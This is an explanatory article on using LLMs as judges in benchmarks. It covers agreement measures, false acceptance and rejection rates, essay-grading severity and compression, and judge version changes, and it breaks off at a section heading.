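# LLM judges and human evaluation: when automated scores are too low, and what that means for benchmarks

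## How an LLM judge works and how its scores can miss the human standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare AI systems. When every task has one short answer, a simple program can check whether the system chose the right option or produced the right number. Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or giving health advice, cannot be checked this way, so many benchmarks now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as a judge. An LLM judge is prompted to score, grade or compare responses, usually those of another model. Its scores stand in for the scores people would have given, but it may rate a system well below or well above the level people would, and the published score does not show which.

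### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM judging as a process in which the evaluator combines the material under review with a context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some examples), the model continues the text, and the evaluator reads a score, label or choice from the continuation. A judge in this sense is a model together with its prompt. The same model may score the same material differently if the prompt is reworded or the scale is 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 100.

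Most LLM judging uses one of three set-ups. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper that describes them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same three.

In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one response and returns a number. Zheng's group prompted the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model was told to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, in a fixed format that a program can extract. Other prompts replace the loose list of qualities with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies to each response.

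In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. The prompt needs extra safeguards here because models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. They also ran every comparison a second time with the order reversed, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

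Reference-guided grading gives the judge a stored answer to compare with the response. It helps most where the judge cannot reliably identify the correct answer on its own. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, each run with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 (then OpenAI's strongest model) was given a plain prompt and graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when it was prompted to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given that solution as the reference. All of these errors favoured the system being graded, so a benchmark using the plain prompt would have reported too high a score.

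Pairwise comparison scales poorly, because six systems make 15 pairs but 60 make 1,770. Single grades scale easily, but they can miss small differences, and Zheng's group expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The two formats can also disagree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, but still prefer the second when it sees them side by side.

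Benchmarks adopted LLM judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and because the older automatic measures penalise good answers that use different words from a reference text. Those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that a response shares with the reference. An LLM judge assesses meaning, costs little per response, and gives reasons that a developer can inspect. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which an LLM judge needed 96% less time than human experts.

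### The claim of 80% agreement

The most influential evidence that LLM judges agree with people came from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. MT-Bench, one of the two benchmarks it introduced, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same kinds of pairs. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers in 85% of cases, while the labellers agreed with one another in 81%. Agreement of over 80%, the same as between humans, became the standard justification for using an LLM judge.

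Those percentages cover only votes that named a winner. When ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random voting would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart, so a judge will show higher agreement on a test set with many unevenly matched pairs.

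A further limit, which matters more for interpreting benchmark scores, is that the labellers chose between answers rather than scoring them out of ten. The same paper also used GPT-4 to grade single answers and reported average scores on a ten-point scale: 8.99 for GPT-4 itself, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 2.61 for the small model LLaMA-13B. There are no human averages to compare these with. If the judge had taken a point off every response, the order of the answers would have been the same, and so would the agreement figure.

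### Level and order

The signed gap is the judge's average score minus the human average on the same responses. If people give a set of responses 7.0 on average and the judge gives 6.0, the signed gap is −1.0, and the judge underestimates their quality. A positive gap means the judge overestimates it.

Severity is the related property of the rater: a steady tendency to score lower than a reference group of raters. The signed gap describes one judge on one set of responses, and it could come from a few odd cases. Severity is what remains when the judge marks low again and again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures it as the judge's average displacement from the human scores. Educational testing has a more elaborate method, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries. It models the odds that a rater gives a score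 of c + 1 rather than c:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion (such as coherence), and τ is the added difficulty of getting a score of c + 1 rather than c. For any summary, one extra unit of severity divides the odds of getting the higher score by about 2.7. The model can therefore distinguish a harsh rater from a weak batch of summaries, which an average score cannot do. However, severity is relative to the group of raters being compared, so a model fitted only to LLM judges' scores can show which judge is strictest but not whether any of them is stricter than a person.

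Rank agreement is the extent to which the judge and humans put responses in the same order, regardless of the level of their scores. The usual measure is a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ (unrelated to the severity above), which is 1 when the two orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Five invented responses, marked out of ten, show how little we can learn from it about the level of the scores.

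| Rater | Scores for the five responses | Average | Signed gap | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7 | | |
| Harsh judge | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Compressing judge | 5.5, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8.5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing judge | 10, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 7 | 0 | −1 |

The harsh judge correlates perfectly with people but scores every response a point too low. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation would also miss this error, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. The compressing judge also has a perfect correlation, and its average matches the human average exactly, yet it scores the best response 1.5 points too low and the worst 1.5 points too high. This is scale compression, in which good responses score too low and poor ones too high, so the scores bunch together. The reversing judge matches the human average but ranks the responses in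 the opposite order.

Real judges show the same separation. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 methods of adjusting judges' scores after the fact, and 14 of them brought the scores significantly closer to human ones. The median rank correlation with people was 0.494 before the adjustment and 0.494 after it. The level improved and the order did not move. A study of physics essays, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), found much the same from the other side. Without example answers the judges marked below the human level; with them the marks came close to it, but the order in which the judges put the 55 scripts still bore no relation to the human order. (The human markers hardly agreed on the order themselves, so there may have been little for a judge to match.)

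A judge can also rank outputs much as a person does but disagree about how far apart they are. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares raw output from a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code, with versions that a language model had tidied up. The judge and a human rater ranked them similarly (ρ = 0.77), but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large, almost entirely because it scored the raw output lower than the person did. The correlation alone would not reveal this gap. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, and nobody knows whether the judge or the rater was right.

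All these measures need a human score, which can come from first-person or third-party ratings. A first-person rating comes from the person for whom the response was written. In Chatbot Arena, the other benchmark in the paper by Zheng and colleagues, users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. A third-party rating comes from someone else, such as a crowd worker paid by the task or a doctor who checks health advice written for a stranger. The choice of rater affects how good a judge looks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with 20 collections of human judgments and found that, on graded scales, the models' scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. They speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter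 standards. Those models are now old, but a signed gap between a judge's score and the human average still means little unless one knows whose ratings were averaged, and people disagree about whose ratings to use.

### Agreement beyond chance

For verdicts such as right or wrong, the obvious measure is the share of cases on which judge and human agree. Its weakness is that two raters agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

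κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The same raw agreement rate can describe a discerning judge or one that accepts nearly every response. Suppose a judge and a person each accept half of a set of responses and agree on 90% of them. Two raters who each accepted half at random would agree 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If the judge and the person each accept 90% of the responses and still agree on 90%, random verdicts at those rates would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint acceptances plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint rejections), and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

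*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest application of kappa to LLM judges so far. It covers 21 judges from nine providers, including the leading models of spring 2026, and about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, similar to the 2023 result, but kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement, depending on the judge, and 38.6 points lower on average. The average difference was smaller on JudgeBench (23.7 points), where one of two responses is objectively correct, and on RewardBench (10.2 points), which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one.

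Chance agreement explains only a small part of the drop from a raw agreement of 0.83 to a kappa of around 0.45. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper assumes, correcting for it would lower 0.83 to about 0.75. The rest of the drop must come mostly from pairs that people called ties, which kappa counts and the raw figure leaves out. At that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 63% over all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it, as the example of the two raters shows.

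A kappa of 0.45 is not necessarily poor for this task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) computed Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters, among the human labellers of MT-Bench. Their raw agreement was 82.7%, but their alpha was only 0.478. The judges tested by Norman's group had alphas between 0.36 and 0.51, so the best of them agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though the two calculations may differ in some details. Much of the low kappa on MT-Bench therefore reflects how often people disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Agreement is higher in some other settings, and the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts over ten studies.

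In the same audit, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one test may do badly on another. The small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it ran (a reliability of 0.992), but it also showed the strongest bias of all the judges towards one position in the prompt. Repeatability is no evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always scored every response one point too low would be perfectly repeatable.

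Kappa adds information to correlation. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test of whether their kappa was in the human range. However, swapping the judge's verdicts with the human ones leaves kappa unchanged, so it cannot show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that this requires two separate error rates, measured against trusted labels.

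### From error rates to a published score

The two rates are the false rejection rate, r, which is the share of responses acceptable by the human standard that the judge marks as wrong, and the false acceptance rate, a, which is the share of unacceptable responses that it marks as right. Let p be the true accuracy of a system, the share of its responses that people accept. The judge's "right" verdicts then have two sources. Of the good responses, a share p of the total, it passes 1 − r. Of the bad ones, a share 1 − p, it passes a. The expected score is the sum:

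judged score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

A judge with r = 0.10 and a = 0.20 can score a weak system too high and a strong one too low. If the weak system answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, the judge passes 270 of the 300 good answers and 140 of the 700 bad ones, so the benchmark reports 41% instead of 30%. If the strong system answers 950 correctly, the same judge passes 855 of the good answers and 10 of the 50 bad ones, so the benchmark reports 86.5% instead of 95%. The weak system's score is too high because most of its answers are wrong, which gives the judge more chances to pass a bad answer than to reject a good one. The reverse is true for the strong system.

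| True accuracy | Judged score | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | +11 |
| 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 85% | 79.5% | −5.5 |
| 95% | 86.5% | −8.5 |

Subtracting p from the judged score gives the signed gap, a − p(a + r). It is zero when p = a/(a + r), which for this judge is two thirds. Below that point the judge overestimates, and above it the judge underestimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the same formula in the language of medical testing, where 1 − r is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − a its specificity. Their own example has r = 0.1 and a = 0.3, and there the crossing point is 75%. (Whoever knows r and a can also run the formula backwards and recover p from the judged score.)

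So whether a judge of this kind is harsh or lenient depends on the accuracy of the system it is judging. Most people would call the judge in the table lenient, because it accepts wrong answers at twice the rate it rejects right ones, but it underrates every system that is right more than two thirds of the time. Its average score ranges from 20% for a system that gets everything wrong to 90% for a perfect one. As the systems on a benchmark improve over the years, the same judge will go from overrating them to underrating them, and a developer could mistake the 90% ceiling for a limit of the systems.

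The formula also implies that the judge multiplies every true difference between systems by 1 − r − a, here 0.7. Systems with true scores of 95% and 85% would receive 86.5% and 79.5%, so a ten-point difference becomes seven. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) identifies this factor as Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic medicine, and argues that evaluators who want to compare systems should choose the judge with the highest J. In one of the paper's real cases, two judges looked for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of the responses were violations. One had an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, the other an accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.61. The first judge agreed with the human labels more often but was worse for comparing systems, because it would show a true difference of ten points as about five, while the second would show it as about six.

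Kappa is also misleading here, because it depends on how common each label is. The judge with r = 0.10 and a = 0.20 has a kappa of 0.70 on a system that is right half the time. On a system that is right 95% of the time, its kappa is only 0.39, even though r and a are unchanged and raw agreement rises from 85% to 89.5%.

The judge can be inaccurate even when the signed gap is zero. At the crossing point, it still gets about 13 of every 100 responses wrong, half in each direction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. That judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these errors moved the reported rate by only 0.04. It may be good enough for estimating the overall rate, but not for identifying which recommendations were wrong.

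All of this assumes that r and a are the same for every system on the benchmark. If they are, and r + a is below 1, the judge gets the levels wrong but keeps the systems in the right order. If they differ between systems, the order can be wrong too. Suppose that people accept 85% of one system's answers and 90% of another's, but the second system's unusual phrasing causes the judge to reject 15% of its good answers, compared with 5% of the first one's. If a is 0.20 for both, the judged scores are 83.8% for the first system and 78.5% for the second, so the better system ranks lower. Lee and colleagues also found reversals among real models in Chatbot Arena data, where raw scores from LLM judges sometimes ranked models differently from the human votes.

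## Student essays: judges that grade more harshly than trained people

Student essays are a good test of whether an LLM judge marks too low, because examination boards have long had to deal with severity in human markers. They write detailed rubrics, train people to apply them, and often have two people mark each essay separately, which shows how far trained raters differ. The clearest measurement comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, which the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli released in August 2026. Eleven of its 12 judges scored Brazilian essays below the human reference. Eleven of the 12 also marked American essays, and all of those scored them below the trained raters.

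### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli used 977 essays in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. The Portuguese essays come from an extended version of the public corpus *Essay-BR* (2021) and are practice pieces for the ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam that serves as the entrance test for most universities. ENEM raters give 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000: formal written Portuguese, development of the topic, argument, cohesion, and a proposed solution to the problem discussed. The English essays come from four sets in ASAP, a 2012 collection of American school essays. Two trained raters independently marked each English essay.

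The judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each received a rubric and an essay and returned only scores, under a length limit that left no room for written reasoning. Each marked every essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data, so the main results were not chosen afterwards for being striking. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English scores because its provider cut off access partway through.

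| Judge | ENEM signed gap (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores, ENEM | ASAP signed gap (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | no data |
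| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On average, the 12 judges scored the ENEM essays 88 points lower than the human graders did. The most lenient and harshest judges were 219 points apart, or about 44 points per competency, more than a full step of the marking scale. These two judges had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and was the third harshest.

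The weak point of the ENEM result is the human reference. *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays* (Rossman, Silveira and Mauá, 2026) explains that at least two certified raters mark each essay in the official exam, and a third may review it if they differ by more than 80 points on a competency or 100 in total. The scores in Sunkavalli's data come from websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has only one set of scores, with no record of who gave it. Experienced graders have also found that the websites' essay questions do not quite match the official ones. If the website scores are generous, the judges will look harsher than they would beside official raters. A different reference would shift every judge's gap from the human scores by the same amount, leaving the 219-point spread between judges unchanged.

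ASAP does not have this problem, and the gap there is larger. Averaged over the four sets, the judges scored below the mean of the two trained raters by 12% to 31% of the scale, while the raters differed from each other by about 1%. Every judge scored below the human average on every set. The smallest gap, −1.1% for Qwen3 32B on a set of long narratives, was about as large as the difference between the two raters. The largest was −42.3%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set with marks from 1 to 6, where it scored essays about two marks too low.

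Severity also depends on the task and the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient in Portuguese and harsh in English. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed almost the same (Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was 0.89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably (0.56), so which judge is harshest in English depends partly on the wording. Averaging each judge's three scores for an essay did not remove the harshness.

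### Harshness in other essay tests

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) independently found the same pattern in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. They tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on three other essay collections, with two prompts each. In all 30 combinations, the judge's average score was lower than the human average, by 0.05 to 1.57 points on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 6.

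Most of the harshness was in scores for the mechanics of writing. On essays by learners of English, the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar 1.04 points and conventions 1.05 points too low on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 too low. In another collection of essays, it scored content slightly too high (+0.18). The prompt for these scores only named the qualities to score. Adding the full rubric nearly closed the gap where the judge gave one overall mark (from −0.39 to −0.05), but widened it where the judge gave six separate marks (from −0.66 to −0.83).

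Kucia and colleagues suggest that the judges defaulted to the standard of an ideal native speaker because the prompt did not mention the writer's age or first language, which human raters routinely allow for. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, added the student's school grade to the prompt and saw only modest improvements that did not hold across models or collections.

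Judges can also be too lenient with students. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with pairs of human assessors on Estonian trial exams worth 27 points. On 781 essays from the 9th grade, the judges' scores ranged from 3.66 points below the human scores (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 1.71 above (GPT-4.1), and o4-mini showed no gap. On 764 essays from the 12th grade, both models tested were lenient, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 1.73 points and GPT-4.1 by 4.68, or 17% of the scale. A prompt warning GPT-4.1 against leniency only reduced this to 4.27 points.

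Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the younger students harshly and the older ones leniently. The two exams have similar rubrics, but assessors expect more of a 12th grader, and the judges may not have raised their standard to match. If so, failing to adjust the standard to the writer could make a judge too harsh on language learners and too lenient on school leavers.

### Why the strongest essays can lose the most

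A single average gap between judge and human scores can hide scale compression, where judges score weak essays higher than humans do and strong essays lower. Sunkavalli sorted the ENEM essays into fifths by human score. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, which is more than 20% of the scale.

However, regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern even if the judges did not compress the range of scores at all. Human scores depend partly on luck, because a rater may be in a generous mood or miss a mistake. The highest-scoring essays include more than their share of lucky ones, so a second score will tend to be lower for them and higher for the lowest-scoring essays.

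Suppose two human raters have the same average and the same spread of marks, and their marks correlate at 0.7. Essays that the first rater placed 100 points above or below the average will be placed only about 70 points from it by the second. Whichever rater's marks we use to select the essays, the other rater will seem to be compressing the scale. This illusion is stronger when the correlation is lower, as on the ENEM, where it is about 0.5.

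Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using the two ASAP raters separately, sorting the essays by the first rater's score and then comparing the judge with the second rater. Chance errors in the first rater's scores still affect which essays are in the top group, but they don't affect the second rater's scores. Scores from an accurate judge and from the second rater should therefore move back towards the average by the same amount, and the difference between them should stay constant from the weakest group to the strongest. A downward slope in that difference is evidence of real compression.

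On two of the four sets, all 11 judges had a downward slope. The median slope was −0.72 points on a five-point range in one set and −3.28 points on a twelve-point range in the other. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, the long narratives, the pattern reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 points on a 25-point range, so the judges were harsher on weak essays than on strong ones. Compression therefore occurs only on some essay tasks, and the ENEM figures of +62 and −216 are upper limits.

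Mathew and colleagues examined the reasons for the pattern in the two ASAP sets where Sunkavalli's check confirmed it, and in a collection of essays by learners of English. They read essays on which judges and people disagreed widely. Some were short and thin, and the judges gave them credit for answering the question. Others had received full marks from people despite small mistakes. An automatic checker flagged at least one error in every top-scoring essay, most often in spelling. The human raters had not lowered the score for these errors, but the judges did, and mentioned them in their comments.

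LLMs also bunch their marks when grading university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. They tested 27 prompts per model on a sample of the assignments and kept the most accurate one for each. The chosen prompts described the usual grade distribution, and GPT-5.4's also included an instruction to avoid crowding marks into the middle. All three models still bunched their marks there. Averaging the three models' marks did not help, because they all made the same error.

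OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on the same assignments, found that every model scored work that people had marked at 75 several points lower, and work marked at 50 several points higher. Judge and human marks agreed on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The mean human mark at Cambridge was 68, so the judges would have marked a typical Cambridge assignment too low. Regression to the mean may account for some of the difference, and the two-rater check can't be repeated here because each assignment had only one agreed human mark. The judges' marks were also less spread out than the human ones. That finding does not depend on how the essays are sorted, although chance errors by human markers would slightly widen the spread of the human marks.

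### What harsh marking does at a pass mark

A gap of 100 or 200 points matters most when a score decides something. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM scale and applied it to the scores from Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. Essays that passed by the human reference and failed by the judge made up 56% of all the essays. Only 1% went the other way. (The false rejection rate must be higher still, since the reference did not pass every essay.)

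One correction is to measure the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on an anchor set, then add it to every score. With 100 anchor essays, this cut wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of decisions were still wrong. Adding a constant also lifts weak essays that were just below the pass mark, and it cannot change the order of the essays. Nova Lite's correlation with the human scores was only 0.47, so many essays were already in the wrong order. Where scores are compressed, the correction works less well, because the constant that suits an average essay is too large for a weak one and too small for a strong one.

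Across all the judges, the typical error (root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 191 points before correction. Correcting with 10 anchor essays reduced it to 167, and adding more helped only a little, with errors of 162 for 30 essays and 160 for 100. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the error remained after either correction. Sunkavalli ran these tests after completing the planned ones, so they are exploratory.

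Doubts about the practice websites do not affect the equivalent test on ASAP. Sunkavalli took one ASAP set with marks from 1 to 6, put the pass mark at 4 and used the second human rater to decide which essays deserved to pass. Individual judges failed deserving essays in 11% to 86% of the total, with a median of 66%. The first human rater, judged by the same standard, did so in 4%.

Severity made no clear difference to which judge did best. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, then removed each judge's average harshness and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and randomly shuffling the corrections among the judges could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test could have missed real reversals smaller than about 0.11. It also concerns the order of the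 judges, so it provides little evidence on whether a harsh judge would misrank essays or the systems on a benchmark.

### When the judge is upgraded

Companies regularly replace their models with newer versions, so a benchmark that uses the newest one as its judge may change its scale without anyone noticing. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
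|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, some up and some down. Anyone who marked last year's students with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation in the human scores, even if the students wrote just as well. The correlation with human scores rose slightly in the same upgrade, from 0.51 to 0.53. Weighted kappa, which is partly sensitive to the overall level of scores, fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but like ordinary kappa it doesn't show whether the judge scores higher or lower than people do.

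Re-anchoring each version nearly eliminated the false decline, leaving an average of −0.1 points. Re-marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100 essays. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one commercial service, so some of the change could come from how that service ran them.

### Bar exam answers with full marks

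Another way to test for harshness is to give a judge work that people have already marked as perfect. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) did this in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, while building a benchmark from the written part of the Brazilian bar exam. Candidates draft a legal document for 5 points and answer four questions for 1.25 points each, and they need 6 out of 10 to pass. The researchers found three real exam papers that successful candidates had shared online, typed them up from photographs, and gave them to three judges along with the examiners' model answers and points tables.

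| Paper | Examiners | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 9.40 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.35 | 7.79 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 7.45 |

Two of the three judges marked the perfect paper down. All three gave no credit for one item in the legal document, a request for a preliminary hearing worth 0.20, and DeepSeek-R1 took off another 0.40 elsewhere. GPT-4o's impossible total of 10.35 came from two errors. It awarded 2.00 on a question worth 1.25, and it added up its marks for the legal document as 4.60 instead of 4.80. Without these errors, its total would have been 9.80, the same as o1's. Pires and colleagues thought the judges' reasons for departing from the examiners' marks were defensible, so the judges were not necessarily wrong.

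The deductions are small, and any error on a paper with full marks must be a deduction, since a judge that follows the rules cannot go above 10. The judges made a larger error in the opposite direction on the civil law paper, a bare pass, which all three raised by at least 1.35 points. Lowering high marks and raising low ones would fit scale compression, but three papers are far too few to establish it, and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. In labour law, o1 matched the examiners' total exactly because it gave 0.60 too little on one question and 0.60 too much across three other parts of the paper.

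For the benchmark, o1 then marked answers written by AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all 21 exams, while GPT-4o averaged 6.87 and passed 18. If o1 treats a borderline AI answer as it treated the civil law paper, some of those passes should be fails. Judges may also be more lenient towards text written by AI than towards text written by students. Pires and colleagues had no failed papers to test, so nobody knows how o1 would have marked one.

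## Questions with a stored answer: correct responses marked wrong

Questions with a stored answer should be easier for an LLM judge to mark than essays, on which markers can reasonably disagree. People seldom disagree about whether a factual answer is correct, and the judge only has to recognise the stored answer when it appears in other words. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used trivia questions for this reason, and its three human graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. LLM judges come fairly close to that, but they still reject some correct responses, and sometimes the stored answer is itself wrong.

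### How the comparison works

*Cognis* (2026), a paper on a memory system for chatbots, prints a typical grading prompt. A program inserts each question, its reference answer and the system's response into the prompt. The judge returns one word, CORRECT or WRONG, and the system's score is the share of responses labelled CORRECT. The judge does not see the conversation that the question is about, so it cannot check the reference answer.

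To choose the label, the judge must find the part of the response that answers the question and decide whether it means the same as the reference. This can be difficult when a valid paraphrase shares no words with the reference, or when the two answers use different formats. For example, one reference answer in LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, is "the weekend after 3 June 2022". A response of "4–5 June 2022" would be right, but the judge has to know which dates that weekend fell on to recognize the match.

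A judge may also mistake a correct detail for an error because the reference lacks it. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with a worked example in its grading prompt. The reference says only that Michelangelo had a round head, and the response gets the point even though it also describes his forehead and brow. Finally, if the reference is incomplete or wrong, a judge that follows it will reject the right answer.

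### "$5" and "5 dollars"

Format errors are most common where a simple program does the grading. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a benchmark question with the answer "$5" on which the grader rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00". The article reports on *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of nine widely used benchmarks that includes a very similar case from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The grader accepted "$7" as the total price of 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives its prices to two decimal places.

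This grader took the last number in a response as the answer instead of using an LLM judge, so it also failed responses that gave the right total and then repeated a figure from the question. People inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions and found flaws in about 30. The grading was at fault in roughly 28 of those, one question was ambiguous, and one had a wrong reference answer.

Truong and colleagues found suspect questions by looking at which models failed them. If a test measures one ability, models that do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given question right. A question that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right is probably flawed. The researchers ranked the questions in each benchmark by how far they departed from the expected pattern and gave the 50 most suspicious to human reviewers, who confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

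Flaws like these can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. The paper reports only the combined effect of the revision, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from fixing formatting problems and how much from fixing ambiguous questions or wrong references. About 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, according to an earlier count that excluded grading faults. Leading models answer nearly all the others correctly, so a few points can separate first place from last.

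LLM judges handle this problem well. Truong and colleagues used one, OpenAI's o1, to look for questions with faulty grading, and 98% of the questions it flagged were actually flawed. But a judge flexible enough to accept "5 dollars" may also accept answers that are only nearly right.

### REMem: a lenient judge that would underrate a strong system

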